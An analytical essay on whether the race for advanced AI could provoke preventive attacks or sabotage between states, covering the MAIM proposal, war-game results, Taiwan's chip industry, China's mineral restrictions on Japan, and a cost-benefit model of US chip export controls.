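RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether a state might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. It sets out the variables that shape this risk and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises the answer in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", meaning that the risk depends on what leaders think the technology will do.

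RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the research, warns that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A government that thought the chance of decisive AI was somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent would, on average, be above the example's 19 per cent threshold. But it would do better to wait if it expected to know more in six months and could still attack then.

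Import AI points out that people who urge governments to take AI seriously by saying that powerful AI will transform the world also give policymakers the belief that makes a preventive attack look sensible. The warning is honest if they believe it, and it may be necessary for good policy. Race framing carries the same risk, since an American official who convinced Beijing that AI would settle the balance of power would raise *q* for the government most likely to fall behind. Chan found little sign of that belief in China so far.

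American leaders would have the same motive to attack if China seemed about to overtake the United States and they thought that nothing else would matter after that.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of war before one state builds it. It treats the commitment problem as the more important. That ranking seems right when both sides understand the race, but less so if one misjudges the other's progress.

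### Sabotage instead of war

Hendrycks and his colleagues think states can stop each other's AI projects without a major war. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would disable the project.

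Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies read an AI company's messages and steal its plans.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, chips or the model itself, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

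*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major AI powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, because the projects are so hard to protect. No defence can reliably stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly on the grounds that China would attack it rather than wait for the result.

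A small change to the worked example supports the idea that sabotage is more likely than war. Suppose the lagging state loses 0.2 by attempting sabotage, which has an even chance of removing the threat from the rival's AI. Sabotage is then worth trying if *q* is above about 15 per cent, even if the state would lose 3 in a full war, which would never be worthwhile. Nuclear weapons can therefore rule out war without ruling out an attack on a training run. But if sabotage also carries a 10 per cent chance of starting that war, the threshold rises to about 32 per cent, so the case for sabotage depends on keeping it limited.

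Hendrycks and his colleagues propose several ways to do this. Governments would tell each other in advance which acts they would respond to and how. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Inspectors would check that a site was running ordinary services and not developing a dangerous new model. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether the site complied, so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

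The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it must act while its rival is still doing research, based on intelligence about what that research might achieve. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if "any" rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so a false belief would be enough to trigger one.

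Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and his colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the sabotage and limits the diplomatic fallout. But they also say that deterrence works only if each side knows the other is ready to attack. A company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. If the attacker reveals what it did, it risks the fallout that secrecy was meant to limit.

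Prepared sabotage could also encourage a first strike. If each government had secret access to the other's data centres, it might use that access early for fear of losing it. Powell's analysis covers this case, because a state that passes up the chance to strike first gives its rival the chance, which is itself a shift in power. Fearon doubts that this motive is usually strong enough to start a war on its own. In July 1914, European leaders believed attacking first brought large military benefits, but this concerned them only late in the crisis.

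A state that sabotages a rival's programme may still resort to force later. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and his colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so bombing it was much less risky than it would be for China or the United States to bomb the other.

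*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce limits on AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. RAND researchers propose a related strategy, "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons. The aim is to ensure that falling behind for a time would not be a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it.

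This resembles the case in the worked example where the rival's AI halves the lagging state's share instead of ending it, and both sides have less reason to attack. But Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage. If the United States protected its data centres and China did not, China might conclude that it had to attack before the protections were finished. Protecting nuclear forces and power grids would be less provocative, because it reduces what a country could lose without helping it to win.

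### What players do in simulated races

No state has been close to superintelligence, so researchers have used role-playing games to explore how governments might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. There were usually four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

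Each turn covered about two years. Each team decided how to use its AI researchers and computing power, and could take two policy actions of its own invention. The teams chose without knowing what the others were doing, and could keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, using dice and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The goal was "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

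In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The typical example was a cyberattack in which China and Tencent tried to halt Alphabet's project or steal the technology. Some games escalated to military conflict, and in a few the players used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome. The facilitators say the games made them much more worried that fear about AI could lead to direct military conflict.

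Players' behavior in the games fits the theory fairly well. They attacked when a decisive system seemed close, and they usually tried hacking before open force. Secret growth in cyber power sometimes caused more instability than an open military build-up, as one would expect if hidden capabilities make governments fear a sudden shift. But the games were often unlike a simple race with one winner, because several teams frequently reached the final technology in the same turn and theft could quickly erase a lead.

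The governments agreed to slow down or build the technology together in only a few games, and in those games at least one team usually cheated. No team delayed using its final system because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators almost always offered the choice to do so.

These results are weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of attacks, and facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Three people who helped design the game also ran the sessions, judged the outcomes and wrote up the results. They acknowledge that this could have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also designed the game partly to teach people about catastrophic AI risk, and made AI advance faster in it than they then expected in reality. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than they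 had thought.

Most of the 43 sessions took place in Europe or the United States, including 21 in Britain and seven in America, and there is no record of one in China. At least 39 included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, so many players knew the argument that losing the race would be a disaster, but they were guessing how Chinese leaders would respond to it. Players also knew that a nuclear war would end the game without killing anyone, which must have made them bolder.

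Every group in Intelligence Rising played under conditions resembling a race, so the results can't separate the effect of race framing from the effect of the rules. Separating the two would take a randomised comparison in which only half the groups were told to expect a permanent winner.

The facilitators came to believe that the best endings depended on an early agreement to let both democratic and authoritarian governments survive, whoever built the technology first. Such an agreement would remove the losing side's strongest reason to attack. But the winner could still break the agreement, so they suggest building safeguards into the AI systems themselves, which would require the United States and China to inspect each other's most secret work.

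## How the AI race bears on war over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a major war between the United States and China, and it also makes most of the chips on which American AI depends. Competition over AI could change the risk of such a war in four ways. Chip controls reduce what China would lose by attacking the island. China could target Taiwan's chip plants if it feared a decisive American lead in AI. American dependence on the plants could deter China from attacking, or draw the United States into the fighting. Moving chip production to the United States could weaken the American reason to defend Taiwan. These effects are all plausible, but Taiwanese politics, the state of China's armed forces and American resolve probably matter more.

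The mineral dispute is more directly connected to Taiwan. China has restricted exports to Japan since January 2026 because the Japanese prime minister said that Japan could respond militarily to a Chinese attack on the island.

### What China would lose without Taiwan's chips

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, gives the fullest argument that chip controls make war more likely. His February 2025 Stratechery article, *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, assumes that a war would destroy TSMC's plants. As long as China needs TSMC's chips, he argues, it has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone. The United States has gradually weakened that reason by acting against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, barring Huawei from TSMC in 2020 and imposing wider controls since 2022. Chinese companies have learned to manage with chips from SMIC,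 China's main chip manufacturer, while the American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC.

Thompson would let Huawei make its chips at TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best products. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC would fall behind and China would depend on Taiwan again. He admits this would remove the main constraint on Chinese AI. The choice between his plan and Amodei's opposite advice depends on whether one fears a war over Taiwan more than a Chinese lead in AI. The November 2026 rule moved policy further from Thompson's plan, since TSMC responded by pausing some shipments to Chinese customers.

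The main weakness of Thompson's argument is that chips are only one of the things China would lose. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of its annual output, and would cut China's output by nearly 17 per cent. Even if a tenth of China's loss came from chips that the United States had already denied it, an attack would still cost China about 15 per cent of its output. Thompson made a similar point himself in Stratechery's *Chips and China*, three weeks after the October 2022 controls. The controls had made him significantly more concerned, but he still doubted there would be a war, because the two economies were so intertwined that it would ruin both.

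Beijing also might not accept the dependence Thompson wants to restore. He expects Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips if it can get them. But when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, and it might do the same with chips from Taiwan.

### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known case of a trade cut-off that led to war is the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped its oil purchases. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years of reserves. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

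The political scientist Dale Copeland uses this case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) to support his trade expectations theory. Many economists and political scientists argue that trade makes war less likely, while others argue that dependence makes states insecure. Copeland thinks either can be true, depending on whether the dependent state expects the trade to continue. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state while it lasts, and losing it would cost 20. If the state sees a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, the expected value of the trade is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. At 60 per cent the value is −2, even though the state is trading as much as before. The value turns negative once the chance falls below two-thirds, and war to escape dependence then starts to look more attractive.

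On this theory, Beijing's expectations of US policy matter more than how many chips it can buy this year. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" gave Chinese leaders reason to expect further restrictions, and trade truces that last only a few months do little to reassure them. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a sign that restrictions might ease.

But the comparison with 1941 fails in several ways. Japan could pump oil from the wells it captured, whereas captured chip plants would probably produce very little. Japan also faced a deadline, because its navy drew down its oil reserves every month. AI chips keep working for years after delivery, China makes some of its own, and its companies can still rent American chips inside the United States. Japan attacked less than five months after the United States froze its assets, while China has been under chip controls for four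 years, through several rounds of tightening, without attacking Taiwan. Japan also did not face an enemy with nuclear weapons, as China would in a war with the United States.

Copeland's theory may now fit the United States better than China. If Thompson is right, the United States depends on Taiwan more than China does, and a Chinese blockade would cut off supplies that American AI companies cannot replace.

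### Whether the plants would be a target

In January 2026, Amodei likened selling chips to selling nuclear weapons. Thompson replied in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he wrote, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". He had argued earlier that Beijing has been able to wait because its position improves every year. The prospect of decisive American AI would make it prudent to act sooner.

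The preventive motive for war also applies to Taiwan, a target outside American territory. A strike there might look less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than a strike on data centres in Virginia or Texas. Any benefit to China would depend heavily on whether it seized the island's chip plants, destroyed them or cut them off.

TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers weakens China's incentive to seize its plants. War on the Rocks points out that the incentive would be strong if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, because China could then run the captured plants and jump to the technological frontier. But ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine has more than 100,000 parts, and over 800 companies contribute to it, including the German makers of its mirrors and laser. These suppliers would almost certainly stop sending parts and engineers to an occupied Taiwan. Fighting would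 probably also damage the plants.

Chinese missile strikes on TSMC's factories could stop it from making new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The rest of the world has several times as much AI computing power as China, and Chinese factories would probably need many years to close that gap. A strike would slow American AI most if it came years before a decisive system was ready, when Chinese leaders would be least sure one was coming. By the time they were sure, the United States might already have the chips it needed. A strike would also kill people Beijing regards as its own citizens and wreck the most valuable industry on an island it wants to govern. There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders fear American AI enough to do this.

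**Blockading the island.** A blockade could interrupt Taiwan's chip exports without damaging the plants, and Beijing could lift it in return for concessions. It is probably the most useful of these options for a government worried about American AI, though it would be dangerous for China too. *Lights Out* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games about a blockade set in 2028, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese side could board ships with its coast guard, sink them with submarines and mines, use open force at sea, or attack Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan directly. The organisers fixed how far each side could escalate in 21 games and let the players decide in the other five.

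Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days in every scenario, out of coal in seven weeks and out of oil in 20 weeks unless ships got through. Chip plants use a lot of electricity, so their output would presumably fall early. Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade by the Chinese coast guard alone. But when China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, China destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading for the island. Two of the five free games escalated until American missiles hit mainland China and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

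An earlier set of games, CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), simulated a landing on the island.

| | Invasion games | Blockade games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 24 | 26 |
| Usual outcome | The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeat the landing | With American help, convoys keep Taiwan supplied |
| Allied losses | Dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft, tens of thousands of service members | At the highest levels, dozens of American warships and hundreds of aircraft |
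| Chinese losses | Heavy | Heavy, often above American losses |

Neither set of games estimates how likely a war is, because both begin after China has decided to act. The blockade games also exclude nuclear weapons, so they probably understate the worst outcomes, and they give China no AI-related motive. A Chinese leadership that believed it was about to lose the AI race permanently might accept losses that would otherwise deter it.

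### Whether American dependence deters or entangles

Taiwanese leaders sometimes call their chip industry a "silicon shield". As the think tank Defense Priorities explains, they mean that because China and the United States both need the chips, China will not invade and the United States will help defend Taiwan. The Taiwanese government has told TSMC to keep its most advanced processes on the island. Thompson thinks Trump is partly right to complain that Taiwan uses the company as leverage for American protection.

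Treating AI as a decisive race ought to strengthen the American half of this shield. If the United States would lose everything by falling behind in AI, it could hardly let China take the plants or cut them off. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026* reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit considers an invasion unlikely and calls probable American intervention the biggest deterrent. In the war games, Taiwan could not hold out alone against a Chinese military blockade, which supports this view.

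An invasion could destroy Taiwan's chip plants within days. American forces could not then save them, and a president who cared only about chips would have no reason to send troops. Beijing can see this too, so American dependence on the chips deters an invasion less than it first appears to. That dependence is more likely to draw the United States into a fight over a blockade, because the plants would still be standing and American companies would need their output within weeks.

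The United States has come to depend more on Taiwan's chips, but so far specialists are not convinced that China sees it as more committed to the island. In December 2025, Lin, Hart and colleagues asked 79 former American officials and China specialists how Beijing viewed the American commitment to Taiwan (*Surveying the Experts*, 2026). About 68 per cent agreed that Beijing thought it was weaker than a year before, although American AI companies had spent that year buying as many of TSMC's chips as they could get. Trump has given Beijing some reason to think so. After meeting Xi in May, he told Fox News that he did not want Taiwan to declare independence and then have Americans "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war" (DW, *Conflicts remain after Trump-Xi summit ends*, 2026). Specialists also disagree about what the United States would do. Kavanagh, who ran a survey for Defense Priorities, takes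 this as a sign that the American policy of leaving the question open is working.

A president who believed that Taiwan's chip plants would decide the future might try to protect them before any Chinese attack, which could provoke Beijing. Asia Society's *The Stakes* lists a formal deployment of American troops to the island and new security guarantees among the steps that China would find destabilising. Treating AI as a decisive race could make both steps more attractive in Washington.

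### Moving production to the United States

American governments have encouraged TSMC to build plants in Arizona, which would make American AI less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan but might also give the United States less reason to prevent one. But most of the world's most advanced chips still come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and in January 2026 those made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but a new plant takes two or three years to build, so its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected almost no extra supply that year and only a little in 2027. The United States will therefore probably depend on Taiwan for the rest of the decade, which is most of the period when people with short timelines expect decisive AI.

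The dependence goes beyond AI. Cars, appliances and many other products use older kinds of chips, and Taiwan was the largest producer of them in 2022. America's share of the market for these chips was below 10 per cent in 2019. Thompson thinks the older chips would be harder to replace than the advanced ones, because American companies abandoned the necessary factories long ago and have little commercial reason to build new ones.

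Washington's interest in Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons, though not to fight. In 1982 the Reagan administration added the Six Assurances, including one that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. TSMC was founded in 1987. If its plants moved to Arizona, the United States would still have its earlier military and political reasons for supporting Taiwan.

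Relocation would also make Taiwan's chip plants a less attractive target, because China could no longer hold back American AI by attacking Taiwan once American companies could get enough chips at home. Whether relocation makes war more or less likely therefore depends on whether China's doubts about American resolve are more dangerous than its fear of American AI. There is better evidence for the danger from doubts about resolve, but too little production has moved so far to have much effect on either.

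### What specialists on China expect

In CSIS's *Survey Results*, a 2022 poll of 64 experts, 77 per cent thought China would invade immediately if Taiwan declared independence. Beijing's claim to the island goes back to the Chinese Civil War, which ended in 1949 with the defeated Nationalists in control there. In August 2022 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited it. The US chip controls imposed two months later did far more damage to China's economy, but Beijing has responded to those and later controls with protests and mineral restrictions rather than missiles. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, treated the two issues as separate grievances when he told NDTV Profit that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than practically anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan".

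In a CSIS survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts in late 2023, a majority said that China could blockade Taiwan but could not mount an effective invasion (reported in Taipei Times, 2024). Since then, Xi has removed many of the commanders who would have to carry out an invasion. Stratechery's *The Chip Fly in the AI Ointment* reports that he has removed five of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and 50 senior officers since 2023. He removed the most senior, General Zhang Youxia, in January 2026.

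The analyst Amanda Hsiao concluded in March 2026 that the purges had "effectively set aside the option of an invasion" for at least two years. The specialists Lin and colleagues surveyed were less confident. Only 13 per cent thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while about 57 per cent thought the purges would have a major effect but not prevent it. However, they answered before Zhang's fall, and "significant force" includes a blockade as well as an invasion, so the two judgements conflict less than they seem to.

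Lin and colleagues also found that 41 per cent of respondents thought the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, while 24 per cent thought it was lower. They report no question about chips or AI, so the survey can't show whether either led respondents to think the risk had risen. If Hsiao is right about the purges, though, China would be least ready to invade in the same years that many people in the AI industry expect the race to be decided.

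### Taiwan at the Trump–Xi summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Taiwan was the subject of Xi's sharpest warnings. In Beijing in May, he told Trump that disagreement over the island could lead to conflict. The American summary of the talks did not mention Taiwan (Hunnicutt and Chu, 2026, *Xi Tells Trump That Mishandling of Taiwan Could Spark Conflict*). According to Semafor's *Xi warns Trump over Taiwan*, Xi wanted fewer American arms sales to the island, a statement that Washington opposes Taiwan's independence, and looser chip controls. Trump wanted a longer pause in China's rare-earth restrictions.

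These subjects can therefore affect one another, even if neither government publicly offers to trade one for another. The most likely test is a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences for Taiwan, which has awaited Trump's final approval since January. Trump has said that the package could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing. He also said that the Six Assurances had come up in his talks with Xi (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although one of them was meant to keep Beijing out of decisions on arms sales. In the December 2025 survey, 77 per cent of specialists believed that Beijing expected the United States to make at least minor concessions on Taiwan.

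China's control of minerals could help it obtain such concessions, since Trump wants the minerals and has not decided on the arms package. No public evidence shows that he has delayed the package in return for rare earths. If he did, the mineral restrictions would weaken Taiwan's defences without any fighting. This is a more realistic danger than a missile attack on TSMC.

The September summit in Washington produced no major breakthrough, but the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such communications could help during a blockade, when commanders on both sides would have to interpret each other's moves at sea.

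In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) translates the remark as "keep doing the right thing", which would suggest that Beijing was fairly satisfied with American policy. In the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, but Xi had wanted the United States to oppose it. Xi had also called for cooperation on AI risks, but the account doesn't connect those risks or chips with Taiwan.

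Zack Cooper, who studies American strategy in Asia at the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that the leaders agreed on anything about Taiwan. In Fakti.bg's *Expert*, he calls the arms package the most important issue to watch and expects no decision on it until after Xi's visit to Florida in December. He also expects more American limits on chip exports and rising tension in the coming months.

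### China's restrictions on Japan

On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's new prime minister, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. Earlier prime ministers had avoided saying so in public. China demanded a retraction, discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

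It then turned to minerals. Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* gives the sequence:

- On 6 January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces, and for any use that it considered helpful to them.
- On 24 February, it extended the ban to 20 Japanese organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put 20 more under closer scrutiny.
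- In June, Chinese customs recorded no exports to Japan of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium.

Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan reportedly fell by 98 per cent in the first nine months of the year, although The Rio Times could not verify the figure (*Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute*, 2026). The January ban formally applied only to military uses, but civilian companies suffered too. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) lists carmakers among the industries affected.

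China says its aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons (Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026)). The timing suggests Takaichi's remarks were the real cause. Neither the AI race nor the chip controls explain this dispute, but it shows how Beijing can use minerals to punish a government for its position on Taiwan. Beijing also chose the US ally that matters most in a conflict over Taiwan. Cancian calls Japan critical in nearly all of the blockade scenarios, because American forces would need Japanese bases and Japanese ports could receive cargo bound for Taiwan.

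The pressure has had only a limited effect on Takaichi. In January she said that Japan would not automatically join a war between China and the United States over Taiwan, but that abandoning American forces could undermine the alliance. She has never withdrawn the original statement. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 she and Xi shook hands but held no talks.

The American trade truce with China does not protect Japan. China has paused several of its restrictions for the United States but kept its separate restrictions on Japan, and Tokyo has reportedly asked Washington to help get those eased. Other allies may conclude that they could lose their mineral supplies if they publicly support Taiwan, and that the United States will look after its own supplies first.

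China is also vulnerable, because its chipmakers still need Japanese equipment. Jiji Press' *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026) reports that China is looking for other suppliers of chipmaking machines while Japan looks for other sources of minerals. The Chinese brokerage Huaxi Securities said in October that China's chip industry was still far from being able to do without Japan.

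## Whether the costs are justified only on short timelines

The costs of chip controls start immediately and recur every year. The largest benefit supporters claim depends on decisive AI (AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage) arriving while the controls still limit China's computing power. Several analysts therefore conclude that the costs are justified only on short timelines. That is right if the controls do nothing else for American security, but they would also be justified on longer timelines if they weakened China's armed forces enough each year to outweigh that year's costs. If decisive AI is only a year away, new controls may come too late to affect who builds it.

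### Who ties the controls to timelines

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) most directly ties the case for strict chip controls to short timelines. If superintelligence had been a few years away and only American chips could produce it, a blockade might have made sense, because delaying China briefly would have let American companies get there first. Without that prospect, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. Brookings therefore prefers the Trump administration's looser rules for the H200, which cap sales to China at half of what American customers buy and give the government 25 per cent of the price.

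Jake Sullivan called the decision to allow those sales "nuts", but he too thinks the right policy depends on where AI is heading. In an essay that the site Kritik Bakış carries as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Tal Feldman describe eight possible futures and warn against betting everything on one of them. According to Brookings, they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law-and-economics research centre ICLE, contrasts a scenario where transformative AI arrives in two or three years, and controls could limit what China deploys, with one where it takes a decade or more. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence within three to five years would transform American strategy, but he says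 this depends on whether larger models keep improving at a predictable rate.

Brookings assumed in February 2026 that AI progress had levelled off, but later evidence suggests otherwise. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Someone who accepts Brookings' reasoning but not its assumption has more reason to favour tight controls now than in February.

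*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chip policy has little effect on any timeline. If AI transforms the world soon, new chip plants will open too late. If the change is slow, the countries that use AI most widely will gain most, wherever companies make the chips. A commenter named Peter, who works on chip export policy, replied that this leaves out the years in between. He expects export controls to matter a great deal if the change comes between 2025 and 2035, because China probably can't catch up in chip manufacturing before then.

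### A rough calculation

Suppose the controls will limit China's computing power for *W* more years. Counting only the benefit from decisive AI, they are worth keeping if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *W* × (*c* + *h* × *L*)

where:

- *p* is the chance that decisive AI arrives within those *W* years
- *s* is how much the controls raise America's chance of leading when it arrives
- *V* is the value of leading at that moment
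- *c* is the economic cost of the controls per year
- *h* is the risk of war they add per year
- *L* is the loss from a war

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose leading is worth 100 and a war would be a loss of 200. The controls last five years and raise the American chance of leading by ten percentage points. Each year, they cause a direct loss of 0.2 and add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of war. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.4 a year, or 2 over five years. If decisive AI arrives in time, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The controls are therefore worthwhile if *p*, the probability that it arrives in time, is above 2/10, or 20 per cent.

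| Version of the example | Chance of decisive AI within five years above which the controls pay |
|---|---|
| As described | 20% |
| Controls add 0.5% a year to the risk of war | 60% |
| Controls raise the chance of leading by only five points | 40% |
| Controls also bring a military benefit of 0.4 a year | 0% |
| Military benefit of 0.4, but 0.5% a year of added war risk | 40% |
| Controls reduce the risk of war by 0.1% a year | 0% |

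The threshold depends most on the war risk. Raising that risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, a change too small to measure, triples the threshold. The economic cost would have to rise fivefold to have the same effect. Estimates for Taiwan and the mineral dispute show a similar imbalance. Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a war over Taiwan at $10 trillion, so an added risk of 0.1 per cent a year has an expected cost of $10 billion. That is about three times what the Geological Survey estimates a year without Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the United States. The magnet shortages of 2025 do not belong in *c*, because tariffs caused them.

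Supporters of the controls can also argue that *h* is negative. Anthropic says a commanding American lead would deter aggression, whereas Ben Thompson thinks the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely. If Anthropic is right, even a small reduction in the risk of war could justify the controls on any timeline.

The simplest answer to the claim that only short timelines justify the costs is that the controls also weaken China's armed forces. In the example, this military benefit is worth 0.4 a year, equal to the yearly cost of the controls, so even a small chance of decisive AI makes the controls worthwhile. A supporter who expects no decisive AI this century could still break even. This argument requires the benefit to be that large, but China's existing surveillance systems and published models limit it. If the added war risk is 0.5 per cent, the benefit covers only a third of the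 yearly cost.

### How much the controls add to the lead

If the controls raise the American chance of leading by only two percentage points, the expected gain if decisive AI arrives is 2, the same as the cost. The controls would then at best break even, however short the timeline.

In July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls increasingly held China back. Public evidence since then offers little support for that forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the gap at about seven months on a broad index of AI capabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October the evaluation company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above the best models from OpenAI and Google. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and its price was twice that of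 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These comparisons probably understate the American lead, because they cover only models that companies have announced. Anthropic trained three models between July and October that it had not released when METR studied them. Computing power also matters after training. Peter points out that a country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival had equally good models. He adds that better AI could help design better chips and data centres, so a lead of two or three years in computing power might grow. These points are reasons not to infer *s* from a ranking of chatbots, though they don't show that it is as high as ten points.

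The value of leading is also open to dispute. *V* is the difference between an American lead and a Chinese one, so it shrinks if superintelligence would be about equally dangerous in either country's hands. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, on the same forum, alesziegler argues that the controls make sense only for people who are very confident that superintelligence built in a liberal democracy would turn out well, and less confident about one built in China. That overstates it, since even a modest difference between the two could justify the controls. But if *V* is 50 instead of 100, the threshold doubles to 40 per cent.

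### How short the timeline has to be

If the yearly chance stays constant, a 20 per cent chance of decisive AI within five years corresponds to an even chance within about 15 years, which is not a short timeline in the usual sense. Someone whose best guess for decisive AI is the early 2040s could therefore support the controls on the first set of numbers. The 60 per cent threshold is much more demanding, because it corresponds to an even chance within four years. Whether the controls are justified only on short timelines thus depends largely on how much they add to the risk of war.

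The risk of war may rise with belief in short timelines, because a government has more reason to attack if it expects a rival to disarm it soon. Suppose *h* starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.05 percentage points for every ten points that both governments add to their estimate of *p*. The threshold for *p* then doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. If *h* rises twice as steeply, the controls are never justified, because a higher *p* increases the expected harm from war as much as the expected benefit.

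Race framing can therefore make the controls more harmful without making them more effective. A government that privately expected decisive AI by 2030 could keep the controls, defend them on military grounds and drop the race language. Chinese leaders might still guess the real reason from how strict the controls are.

### If decisive AI is very close

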